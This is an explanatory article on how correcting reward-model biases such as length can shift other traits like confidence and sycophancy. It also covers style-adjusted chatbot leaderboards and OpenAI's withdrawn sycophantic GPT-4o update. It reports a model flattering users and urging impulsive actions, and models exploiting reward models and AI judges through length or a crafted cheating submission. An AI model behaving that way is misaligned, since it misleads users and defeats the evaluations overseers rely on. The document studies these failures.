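Whether a correction for length changes confidence depends on how the two go together in the starting model's answers. Suppose we measure both in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and that they follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with covariance matrix S. The reward is a weighted sum of the two features, with weights g. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), as before. For a Gaussian, this moves the averages and leaves the spread and the correlation unchanged:

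shift in the averages = S g / β

Each feature therefore moves partly because of its own weight and partly because of the other feature's weight. Let β be 1, let the reward give length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.4, and let the correlation between them be −0.5, because the starting model's longer answers tend to express more doubt. Training then has these effects:

- length: 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8
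- confidence: −0.5 × 1 + 0.4 = −0.1

The answers get much longer and slightly less confident. Now suppose a developer notices the length and sets its weight to zero:

- length: −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2
- confidence: 0.4

Length is no longer a problem, but confidence now rises. The reward for confidence was already 0.4, but the length bonus had masked its effect because longer answers also expressed more doubt. If the developer goes further and gives length a weight of −1, length falls by 1.2 and confidence rises by 0.9.

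With a different starting model, the same correction can have no side effect or the opposite one:

| Correlation between length and confidence at the start | Shift in confidence with the length bonus | Shift in confidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| +0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Correlations with length in real data can be hard to guess. *Reward Bias Substitution* also examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although it did not noticeably do so in the GRPO experiment.

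### Five possible outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies the effect of a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. It checks whether the true quality of the answers changed and whether any other *spurious* feature changed. A feature is spurious if it doesn't help predict an answer's quality once we know the question and the answer's other features.

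| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | rises | stay the same |
| Contaminated success | rises | at least one moves |
| Bias substitution | stays the same or falls | at least one moves |
| Overcorrection | falls | stay the same |
| Silent non-op | stays the same | stay the same |

The GRPO experiment is a case of harmful bias substitution, if we measure true quality by accuracy on TriviaQA. Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for a clean fix, because the answers improve overall and nobody has an obvious reason to look for a new fault.

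Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker version would improve the answers. It can also happen because the feature carried useful information, as length does when longer answers explain more, in which case even a partial correction can remove something of value. Testing the correction at several strengths helps distinguish the two causes.

A further label, *audit-distribution sensitivity*, applies when the same recipe leads to different outcomes depending on the data used to calculate the correction. In one of the paper's simulations, changing only the average length in that data reversed the sign of the estimated length bias. The correction then pushed length in the opposite direction, and the outcome changed from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

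### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually check a corrected reward model by scoring it on a fixed collection of answers, for instance by counting how often it ranks the better answer first. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such score can reliably distinguish a successful mitigation from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection.

The proof uses a Gaussian example like the one above, with a third feature for true quality. It varies only the starting policy and keeps the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test answers the same. The test scores do not depend on the starting policy, so they stay the same, but the four starting policies lead to four different outcomes after training. Similarly, in the two-feature example, all three rows of the table share the same original reward weights and the same corrected weights, but confidence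 rises in one row, falls in another and does not change in the third.

True quality changes in the same way. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, with a covariance of 0.3 between length and quality, removing the length bonus lowers average quality by 0.3. If the covariance is −0.3, removing the bonus raises average quality by 0.3. The effect depends on which features occur together in the answers of the policy the developer is about to train, so knowing the true quality of every answer in the test set would not help predict it.

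Tests that measure only rankings also ignore the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training as much as halving β. A correction often also changes the scale of the scores, so two reward models with identical test results can change a policy by different amounts.

The paper's second theorem says that developers can tell the outcomes apart if they also examine answers from the two trained policies and measure quality and the other spurious features in both. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. The practical advice is more useful. The researchers recommend a short training run, or having a model write many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, with at least two different starting models. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A good result covers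 only the features that someone measured, and it still requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers lacked in the first place for open-ended questions.

### What published corrections report

The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish that it worked. With five methods, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when the researchers retested them. For another twelve, the published work reported better answers from the policy but not the other features needed to rule out a side effect. For the remaining thirteen, it did not measure the quality of the policy's answers. Nobody had measured the policy's confidence, even in work that corrected for length.

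Many of the 30 methods may still have worked, and their developers had no reason to know about this standard. But some results are open to more than one reading. For example, the balanced-data correction that Bu and colleagues tested made answers shorter and worse. It could have overcorrected, or the training could have strengthened some other feature that nobody recorded.

The new tests included a length correction by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, which estimates how the reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all the answers to a set of everyday requests, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But this figure mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question, and a policy in training gains only from the latter. Within questions, the average strength of the correlation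 hardly changed, from 0.10 to 0.12. After the correction, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers, including three that had favoured longer ones. When one of them was used to choose the best of 64 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, the correction reduced its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### Which biases a linear correction removes

The length correction by Fein and colleagues, mentioned earlier, removes a single direction inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these numbers over wordy answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction p in which length is represented. They scaled p to a length of 1 and removed that direction:

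corrected h = h − α (p · h) p

Here α is the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes the direction completely. The method needs a few hundred examples and no retraining of the reward model.

The length correction worked well on most of the five reward models. Before the correction, a model from the Allen Institute for AI ranked concise correct answers above wrong ones 81% of the time, but wordy correct answers only 56% of the time. Afterwards, the figures were 82% and 76%. An older model called DeBERTa had the opposite problem of preferring long answers, and its accuracy on wordy correct answers fell from 84% to 47%. This was no real loss, because the 84% reflected that preference, and its accuracy on concise correct answers had been about chance.

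The correction also reduced the penalty on doubt, which had ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points across the five models. Afterwards, the effect was less than 4 points in either direction. The corrected models still tended to score the direct version higher when they had ranked the underlying answers correctly and the hedged version higher when they had not, so the correction preserved some useful information about doubt. A bias towards answers in particular positions in a list was harder to remove. The correction greatly reduced it in DeBERTa but made little difference to some of the newer models.

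The effect of a correction depends on its strength and on the reward model. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether reward models scored high confidence above low more often when they could identify the right answer. For one Skywork model, completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39, but a correction 1.5 times as strong reduced it to almost zero. For another, complete removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so a correction that improves one reward model can overcorrect another.

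The method largely failed with sycophancy. Fein and colleagues distinguished harmful agreement, in which a user's wrong suggestion overturns a judgement the reward model would otherwise get right, from helpful agreement, in which a user's correct suggestion corrects a wrong one. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, weighted equally.

| Reward model | Harmful agreement, before and after | Helpful agreement, before and after |
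|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

In every model, helpful agreement fell by more than harmful agreement. The Allen Institute's model lost about two-thirds of its helpful agreement with almost no reduction in harmful agreement, which rose from 76% to 89% on school mathematics. Results on some tests were better than the averages. On one set of reasoning tasks, harmful agreement in Skywork-Qwen-8B fell from 37% to 16%, though helpful agreement also fell, from 57% to 17%.

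The reason seems to be how the reward models represent agreement. A simple classifier could tell wordy answers from concise ones almost perfectly in the newer models, and removing one direction usually took away most of that ability. The same kind of classifier had much more trouble telling harmful agreement from helpful agreement, and in some models did little better than chance. This is understandable, because the two look alike and telling them apart requires knowing whether the user is right.

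Fein and colleagues checked for some side effects. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to everyday requests. With length held constant, an AI judge preferred the corrected model's choices for four of the five reward models, but for the Allen Institute's model it preferred them only 46% of the time. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. These tests could detect a general loss of quality, but they don't show whether the length correction made the chosen answers more confident.

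### Correcting several biases together

In the two-feature example, setting both weights to zero would leave both averages where they started, so a natural response to bias substitution is to correct several features at once. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing only the last layer of a reward model, which turns the internal representation into a score. The method covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

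For each feature, the method finds a direction in the representation that varies with it and reduces the last layer's dependence on that direction. It uses the edit strength that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out comparisons too much. Given a new set of answers, it then estimates which features most affect their scores and applies the corresponding edits. This doesn't require knowing which of those answers people preferred.

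Across five reward models, the version that combines edits raised average accuracy on three tests by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues built the test with the 18.0-point gain from 1,000 pairs in which the losing answer was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on it. In the test with the 8.3-point gain, the better answer always has the plainer style. Neither test can therefore show whether the edits removed a bias or reversed it.

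The results for trained policies are more informative. Liu and colleagues trained two language models with GRPO, once with an original reward model and once with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, judged the answers for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality, out of 10 | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
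|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies became less verbose and less sycophantic than with the original reward, and judged quality did not fall. Asking the judge about *unnecessary* verbosity is also better than counting words. This evaluation is closer to what *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends than most earlier work, because it measures two undesirable features in the trained policies. But the main results do not include the policies' stated confidence or their accuracy on factual questions, the measures that worsened in the length-penalty experiment. A judge rating overall quality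 might miss a confident factual error.

### When the user asks for brevity

All these experiments changed the reward or the reward model. A user who lowers a setting such as OpenAI's verbosity parameter is instead requesting shorter answers from a model that has already been trained, so the 15-point fall on TriviaQA does not estimate the effect of that setting.

A user who asks for shorter answers could still get more confident ones. Suppose that a model, when asked to be brief, gives the kind of answer it gives when it happens to be brief, which is roughly the ideal behind SteerLM's requested marks. In the two-feature example, the policy trained with the length bonus has an average length of 0.8 and an average confidence of −0.1. The correlation between them is still −0.5, so answers one unit shorter are, on average, half a unit more confident. If a user asks for answers with a length of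 −0.2, one unit below the average, their average confidence is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4. The policy retrained without the length bonus had exactly the same averages, so in this simple case turning length down raises confidence as much as correcting the reward does.

A real model may shorten its answers differently, for instance by cutting repetition and keeping expressions of doubt. What it cuts depends on how it learned to be brief. LIFT, for example, rewards keeping to the word limit regardless of what the shorter answer leaves out, so it doesn't specifically encourage the model to keep warnings or expressions of doubt.

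A setting at least affects only the people who use it, and they can change it back. But they are more likely to notice that an answer is shorter than that it is overconfident. Developers could detect overconfidence by also recording the model's stated confidence in the test suggested earlier, which asks the same factual questions at each length level. If confidence rises at the low level and accuracy does not, they could instruct the model to keep its expressions of doubt when it shortens an answer, then repeat the test.

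## Leaderboards that adjust for style

Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes have the same weakness as reward models, because a chatbot can rank higher by writing longer and more heavily formatted answers. The best-known one, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and publishes a ranking that adjusts for them. This doesn't require retraining any model.

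### From blind votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A famous name can't influence the vote directly, but an answer's length and formatting can.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model gives each answer a score, whereas Arena gives each model a single number s for its overall strength. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that started the site, added four style terms to the formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes:

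P(A wins) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

The four z values compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of lists, headers and pieces of bold text. Each starts as a proportional difference:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then puts the four features on a common scale so that their coefficients, the c values, are comparable. The regression estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together from all the votes, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

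| Style features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than the other features. When length is left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than triples, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer, so the coefficient includes the effect of length.

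Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes, and A's answer is always one unit ahead on each of the four features. A 55% win rate means the total inside the sigmoid is 0.20. With the coefficients in the first row, style contributes 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.32. The difference in strength is therefore 0.20 − 0.32 = −0.12, and the formula predicts that A would win only 47% of votes if both models wrote in the same style. On the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, A's 35-point lead becomes a 21-point deficit.

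The regression can separate strength from style because it uses votes on all the models, and the difference in length between their answers varies from prompt to prompt. Votes between these two models alone would not be enough, because A's advantage in style never changes.

### The rankings in 2024

The models in LMSYS's first style-adjusted ranking are long out of date, but their changes in rank show how much style could matter. LMSYS also ranked the models on a subset of harder prompts.

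| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, ranked level with much larger ones before the adjustment for style but fell behind most of them after it. Models with very similar scores can share a rank, so a modest change in score can move a model several places.

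### Adding tone and emojis

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and tone. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's language model, to rate the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. They ran the regression once with all the features and once with only tone and emojis.

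| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Markdown headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Markdown lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Markdown bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Number of emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

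Length still had by far the largest coefficient. Voters favoured an enthusiastic tone over a neutral one, but emojis made almost no difference once the regression included tone. Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun.

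With all the adjustments, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama model had already caused a dispute. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The tone coefficients don't distinguish warmth from flattery, because Gemini was instructed to ignore the user's messages and so could not judge whether praise was deserved. A cheerful correction and a cheerful endorsement of a mistake could both count as very positive, and the adjustment would then treat them alike.

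### How the adjustment became the default

Style control appears to have become the default on the main leaderboards by August 2025. That month, LMArena, as the site was then called, announced an exception in its *Leaderboard Changelog* for the new Search leaderboard, where models answer using web searches. It made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default there because style affected votes differently in search.

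Arena still uses style control. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduces the open-source code behind the leaderboards, including the extra terms for style, so anyone can inspect the calculation.

Arena has since applied the same method to other biases. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

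Appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better, so a leaderboard can remove the effect of position without losing information about quality. Length is harder to adjust for because a longer answer may really be more useful.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Leaderboards with AI judges need a similar correction. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 everyday requests, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate. The benchmark's designers did not correct for length at first, because human raters also preferred longer answers. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference by making their models' answers longer.

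Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit this regression to the judge's choices:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(strength + φ × tanh(d) + instruction)

Here *strength* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and *instruction* accounts for some requests that suit one model better than the other. The difference in length, d, is measured in standard deviations. Because tanh levels off, a difference of three standard deviations counts only about 30% more than a difference of one. The corrected score leaves out the length term and averages the resulting probability over all the requests. Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, but AlpacaEval estimates a separate one, φ, for each model.

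Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the same models either to be as concise as possible while still providing the necessary information or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Win rate with concise answers, before and after correction | With standard answers | With detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
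| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

Before the correction, a one-sentence instruction could move GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 percentage points. Afterwards, it could move the score by about 10 points. Mixtral's score became almost constant, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by switching from concise to detailed answers. That gain could be leftover bias, or the detailed answers could have been better.

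The correction also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, up 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most, which fits the theory that their training had exploited the judge's preference for length.

Across 38 models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after AlpacaEval adjusted for length, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet control for style, so its ranking reflected any preference its voters had for longer answers. The closer match therefore suggests that AlpacaEval's AI judge had favored length more than the voters did.

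Correcting for length can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers won 3.7% of comparisons before correction. A simple version of the correction treated the losses as an effect of length and raised the score to 25.9%. The final version penalizes large values of φ, which lowered the score to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of honest entries.

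### When length carries information

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that judges mostly reward the information in longer answers. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. When they repeated GPT-4's answers three times over, adding length but no information, the answers lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did badly, while answers that covered the question more fully won more often.

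A correction for length can remove real quality if longer answers also tend to be better. Suppose voters care only about how well an answer explains something, and better explanations are always longer. The regression would still give length a positive coefficient, and a model that explained things well would lose part of the credit it deserved. LMSYS acknowledges that showing the steps of a reasoning problem can make an answer both longer and better, and said it hoped to run randomised trials to separate the two effects.

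Hu and colleagues also had people compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with those it wrote when asked for concise answers, detailed answers, or detailed answers that were also relevant and logical. The table shows how often each kind beat the ordinary answers.

| Instruction | Human judges | AI judge, uncorrected | AI judge, length-controlled | Human judges, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
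| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The human judgements in the first column compare answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled score estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal. The length-controlled score is much further from those judgements than the uncorrected score is, but this gap alone does not support the researchers' conclusion that the correction is unreliable.

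The last column comes from AdapAlpaca, the researchers' alternative, which is fairer because it compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer in the same 200-word range. By this measure, the length-controlled estimate is about 2 points too low for detailed answers and 6 points too high for concise ones. For the third instruction it is almost 10 points too low, so the correction seems to have removed a real improvement. AdapAlpaca is still imperfect, since it can compare a 20-word answer with a 190-word one.

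AdapAlpaca also helps show how much of the gain from training is due to length. Training with DPO made three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model write longer answers and win more often. Against reference answers of similar length, their win rates still rose 68 to 84% as much as on ordinary AlpacaEval, so most of the improvement did not depend on writing more than the reference answer.

People in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually rejected padding, but Arena's voters favour longer answers overall, so part of Arena's length coefficient probably reflects useful content. Some of it may also come from voters who skim and take length as a sign of effort.

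A similar ambiguity affects loading time in another leaderboard based on human votes, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may have associated the wait with more careful work. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which reasons at length before answering, from 2nd to 7th place. If the extra time improved its answers, the adjustment penalised the model for using that time. In direct comparisons, Claude models did better on the harder prompts with extended thinking than without it.

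The case for adjusting for formatting is stronger. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text on Scale AI's platform, and adjusting for formatting alone moved it from 9th to 5th place. A developer could probably have fixed much of this by asking for formatted answers, so the original ranking partly reflected the lack of that instruction.

### What the adjustment leaves unchanged

Style control changes the ranking but not the votes. In the earlier example, B overtakes A in the adjusted ranking, but A still has 55% of the votes. A reward model that reproduced those votes would score A's answers 0.20 points higher on average. If a policy started out using both styles equally often and were trained with a 0.20-point bonus for A's style and β at 0.25, it would end up using A's style 69% of the time.

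Developers do receive these votes. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that the site shares some of their feedback with model developers to help improve their models. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced the public release of 140,000 conversations with the winner of each vote. The release also includes token and formatting counts, so developers can adjust for style themselves, but the recorded winners are unadjusted. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that makers of proprietary models had much greater access to Arena data than makers of open ones, which allowed them to tailor their models to the leaderboard.

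Voters' preference for length has shown little sign of fading since LMSYS began measuring it. The length coefficient was 0.249 in the first analysis and 0.238 in April 2025, and LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable in its later data. Style control weakens one incentive to pad answers, because extra length no longer raises a model's rank as much. But a developer can still gain from any feature that voters like and the regression leaves out.

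Dubois and colleagues suggest applying their correction to RLHF as well. A developer could add a length term while training the reward model, then drop it when scoring answers:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + c × difference in length)

Dropping the separate length term is less reliable in a reward model than on a leaderboard. Arena's s is one number for each model, so it can't vary with the length of a particular answer. A reward model reads the whole answer, so it can learn to favour length within r itself, and that preference would remain after the separate term was dropped. The developer would also need a way to keep length out of r, such as the correlation penalty that Bu and colleagues used, and would still have to check the trained policy for side effects such as greater confidence.

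## From the GPT-4o flattery failure to ChatGPT's tone settings

Arena collects votes from visitors to a public site, while OpenAI also collects them inside ChatGPT, where users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI added these votes to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. By the end of the year, ChatGPT had settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis. OpenAI had promised more personalisation after the April failure, but it built these settings mainly in response to later complaints that its next model was too cold.

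### How the update went wrong

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's rules, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user) and fresher data. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users, like other raters, sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not publish the weights of its reward signals or explain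 what the primary one measures.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. As an illustration, suppose a model starts out writing flattering and candid answers equally often, the reward scores flattering answers 1 point lower, and β is 0.25. After training, about 2% of its answers are flattering. Suppose three changes each raise the relative score of flattering answers by 0.4 points. Any one of them alone raises the share of flattering answers to 8%, which a tester could easily miss. With all three, flattering answers score 0.2 points higher than candid ones and their share rises to 69%.

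OpenAI found that the GPT-4o update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By then many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI admitted had not been a primary focus.

### Good results and uneasy testers

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, checks the model's safety and has experienced staff spend time talking to it. It then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test. The April update generally did well in the automated tests, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some staff testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules already discouraged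 it.

OpenAI trusted the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward also came from thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would pass such a test for the same reason that it scored well in training. The staff testers' doubts were valuable because they did not depend on whether users approved.

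The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes "subtle changes" that would help the model guide conversations towards productive outcomes. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

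### Two remedies in one announcement

OpenAI published a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same week, and blamed the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to test for more problems of this kind. It also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, because it argued that with 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

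That argument is sound for features such as emojis. In January 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o use them a bit more freely. By late March, early testers had found that a new version used fewer emojis and less formatting, and OpenAI said it was curious whether users would agree. Both changes applied to all the model's users, so people who liked the January style had to ask for it, for instance in custom instructions, where users can save preferences as free text.

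But the argument doesn't explain what went wrong in April. OpenAI described the withdrawn model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous", and disingenuous support is a fault whatever tone a user prefers. Offering a choice of personalities would not have fixed this for anyone who stayed on the default.

OpenAI already intended to offer personalisation before the failure, which gave it another reason to do so. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, listed customisability among the company's commitments.

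### The return of GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac. Many users complained that the new model sounded less friendly and conversational. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed GPT-4o's removal within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got it back.

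OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. They were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. But The Decoder describes GPT-4o in general as known for its people-pleasing style, so some users may have missed how readily it agreed with them as well as its warmth.

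Choosing between models was a crude way to choose a tone. Someone who went back to GPT-4o for its warmth also got its reasoning ability, its factual errors and its tendency to agree. A separate warmth setting can, in principle, change the tone without changing the rest.

OpenAI moved in that direction in November by adding to ChatGPT's preset personalities, which already included Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported on 12 November that GPT-5.1 had a more conversational tone and added Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. Engadget counts only Professional, Candid and Quirky as new, probably because Friendly and Efficient replaced Listener and Robot.

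The settings for individual features followed on 19 December, nearly eight months after the April rollback. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) links them to the outcry over GPT-5 and notes that some users were already complaining about the tone of its successor, GPT-5.2. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including the new ways to customise them.

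With these options in place, OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure covers all users, it is low partly because most of them couldn't choose GPT-4o. It could still be a lot of people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in 2025 is 500,000. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers kept access through the API.

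### The settings in December 2026

ChatGPT still has the four settings, which OpenAI calls characteristics. Users find them in the Personalization menu and can set each one to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes their effects:

| Setting | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Kinder, more sincere and friendlier | Emotionally neutral, with the same length and completeness |
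| Enthusiastic | More excitement, curiosity and active interest | Calmer and more objective in tone, with the same length and completeness |
| Headers and lists | More headers, lists and tables where they help | Fewer of them and more ordinary paragraphs |
| Emojis | Slightly more | Few in casual replies and none in informational ones |

The settings cover tone, formatting and emojis, all of which Chen and colleagues had included in their analysis of Arena's votes. OpenAI says users can adjust brevity, but these settings include no separate option for it. The nearest is the Efficient personality, which also changes the tone.

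No setting is labelled agreement, praise or honesty. OpenAI presents the characteristics as a way to change the style while keeping the "same capabilities". They probably work as an extension of custom instructions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*. If so, they change the text the model receives before it answers.

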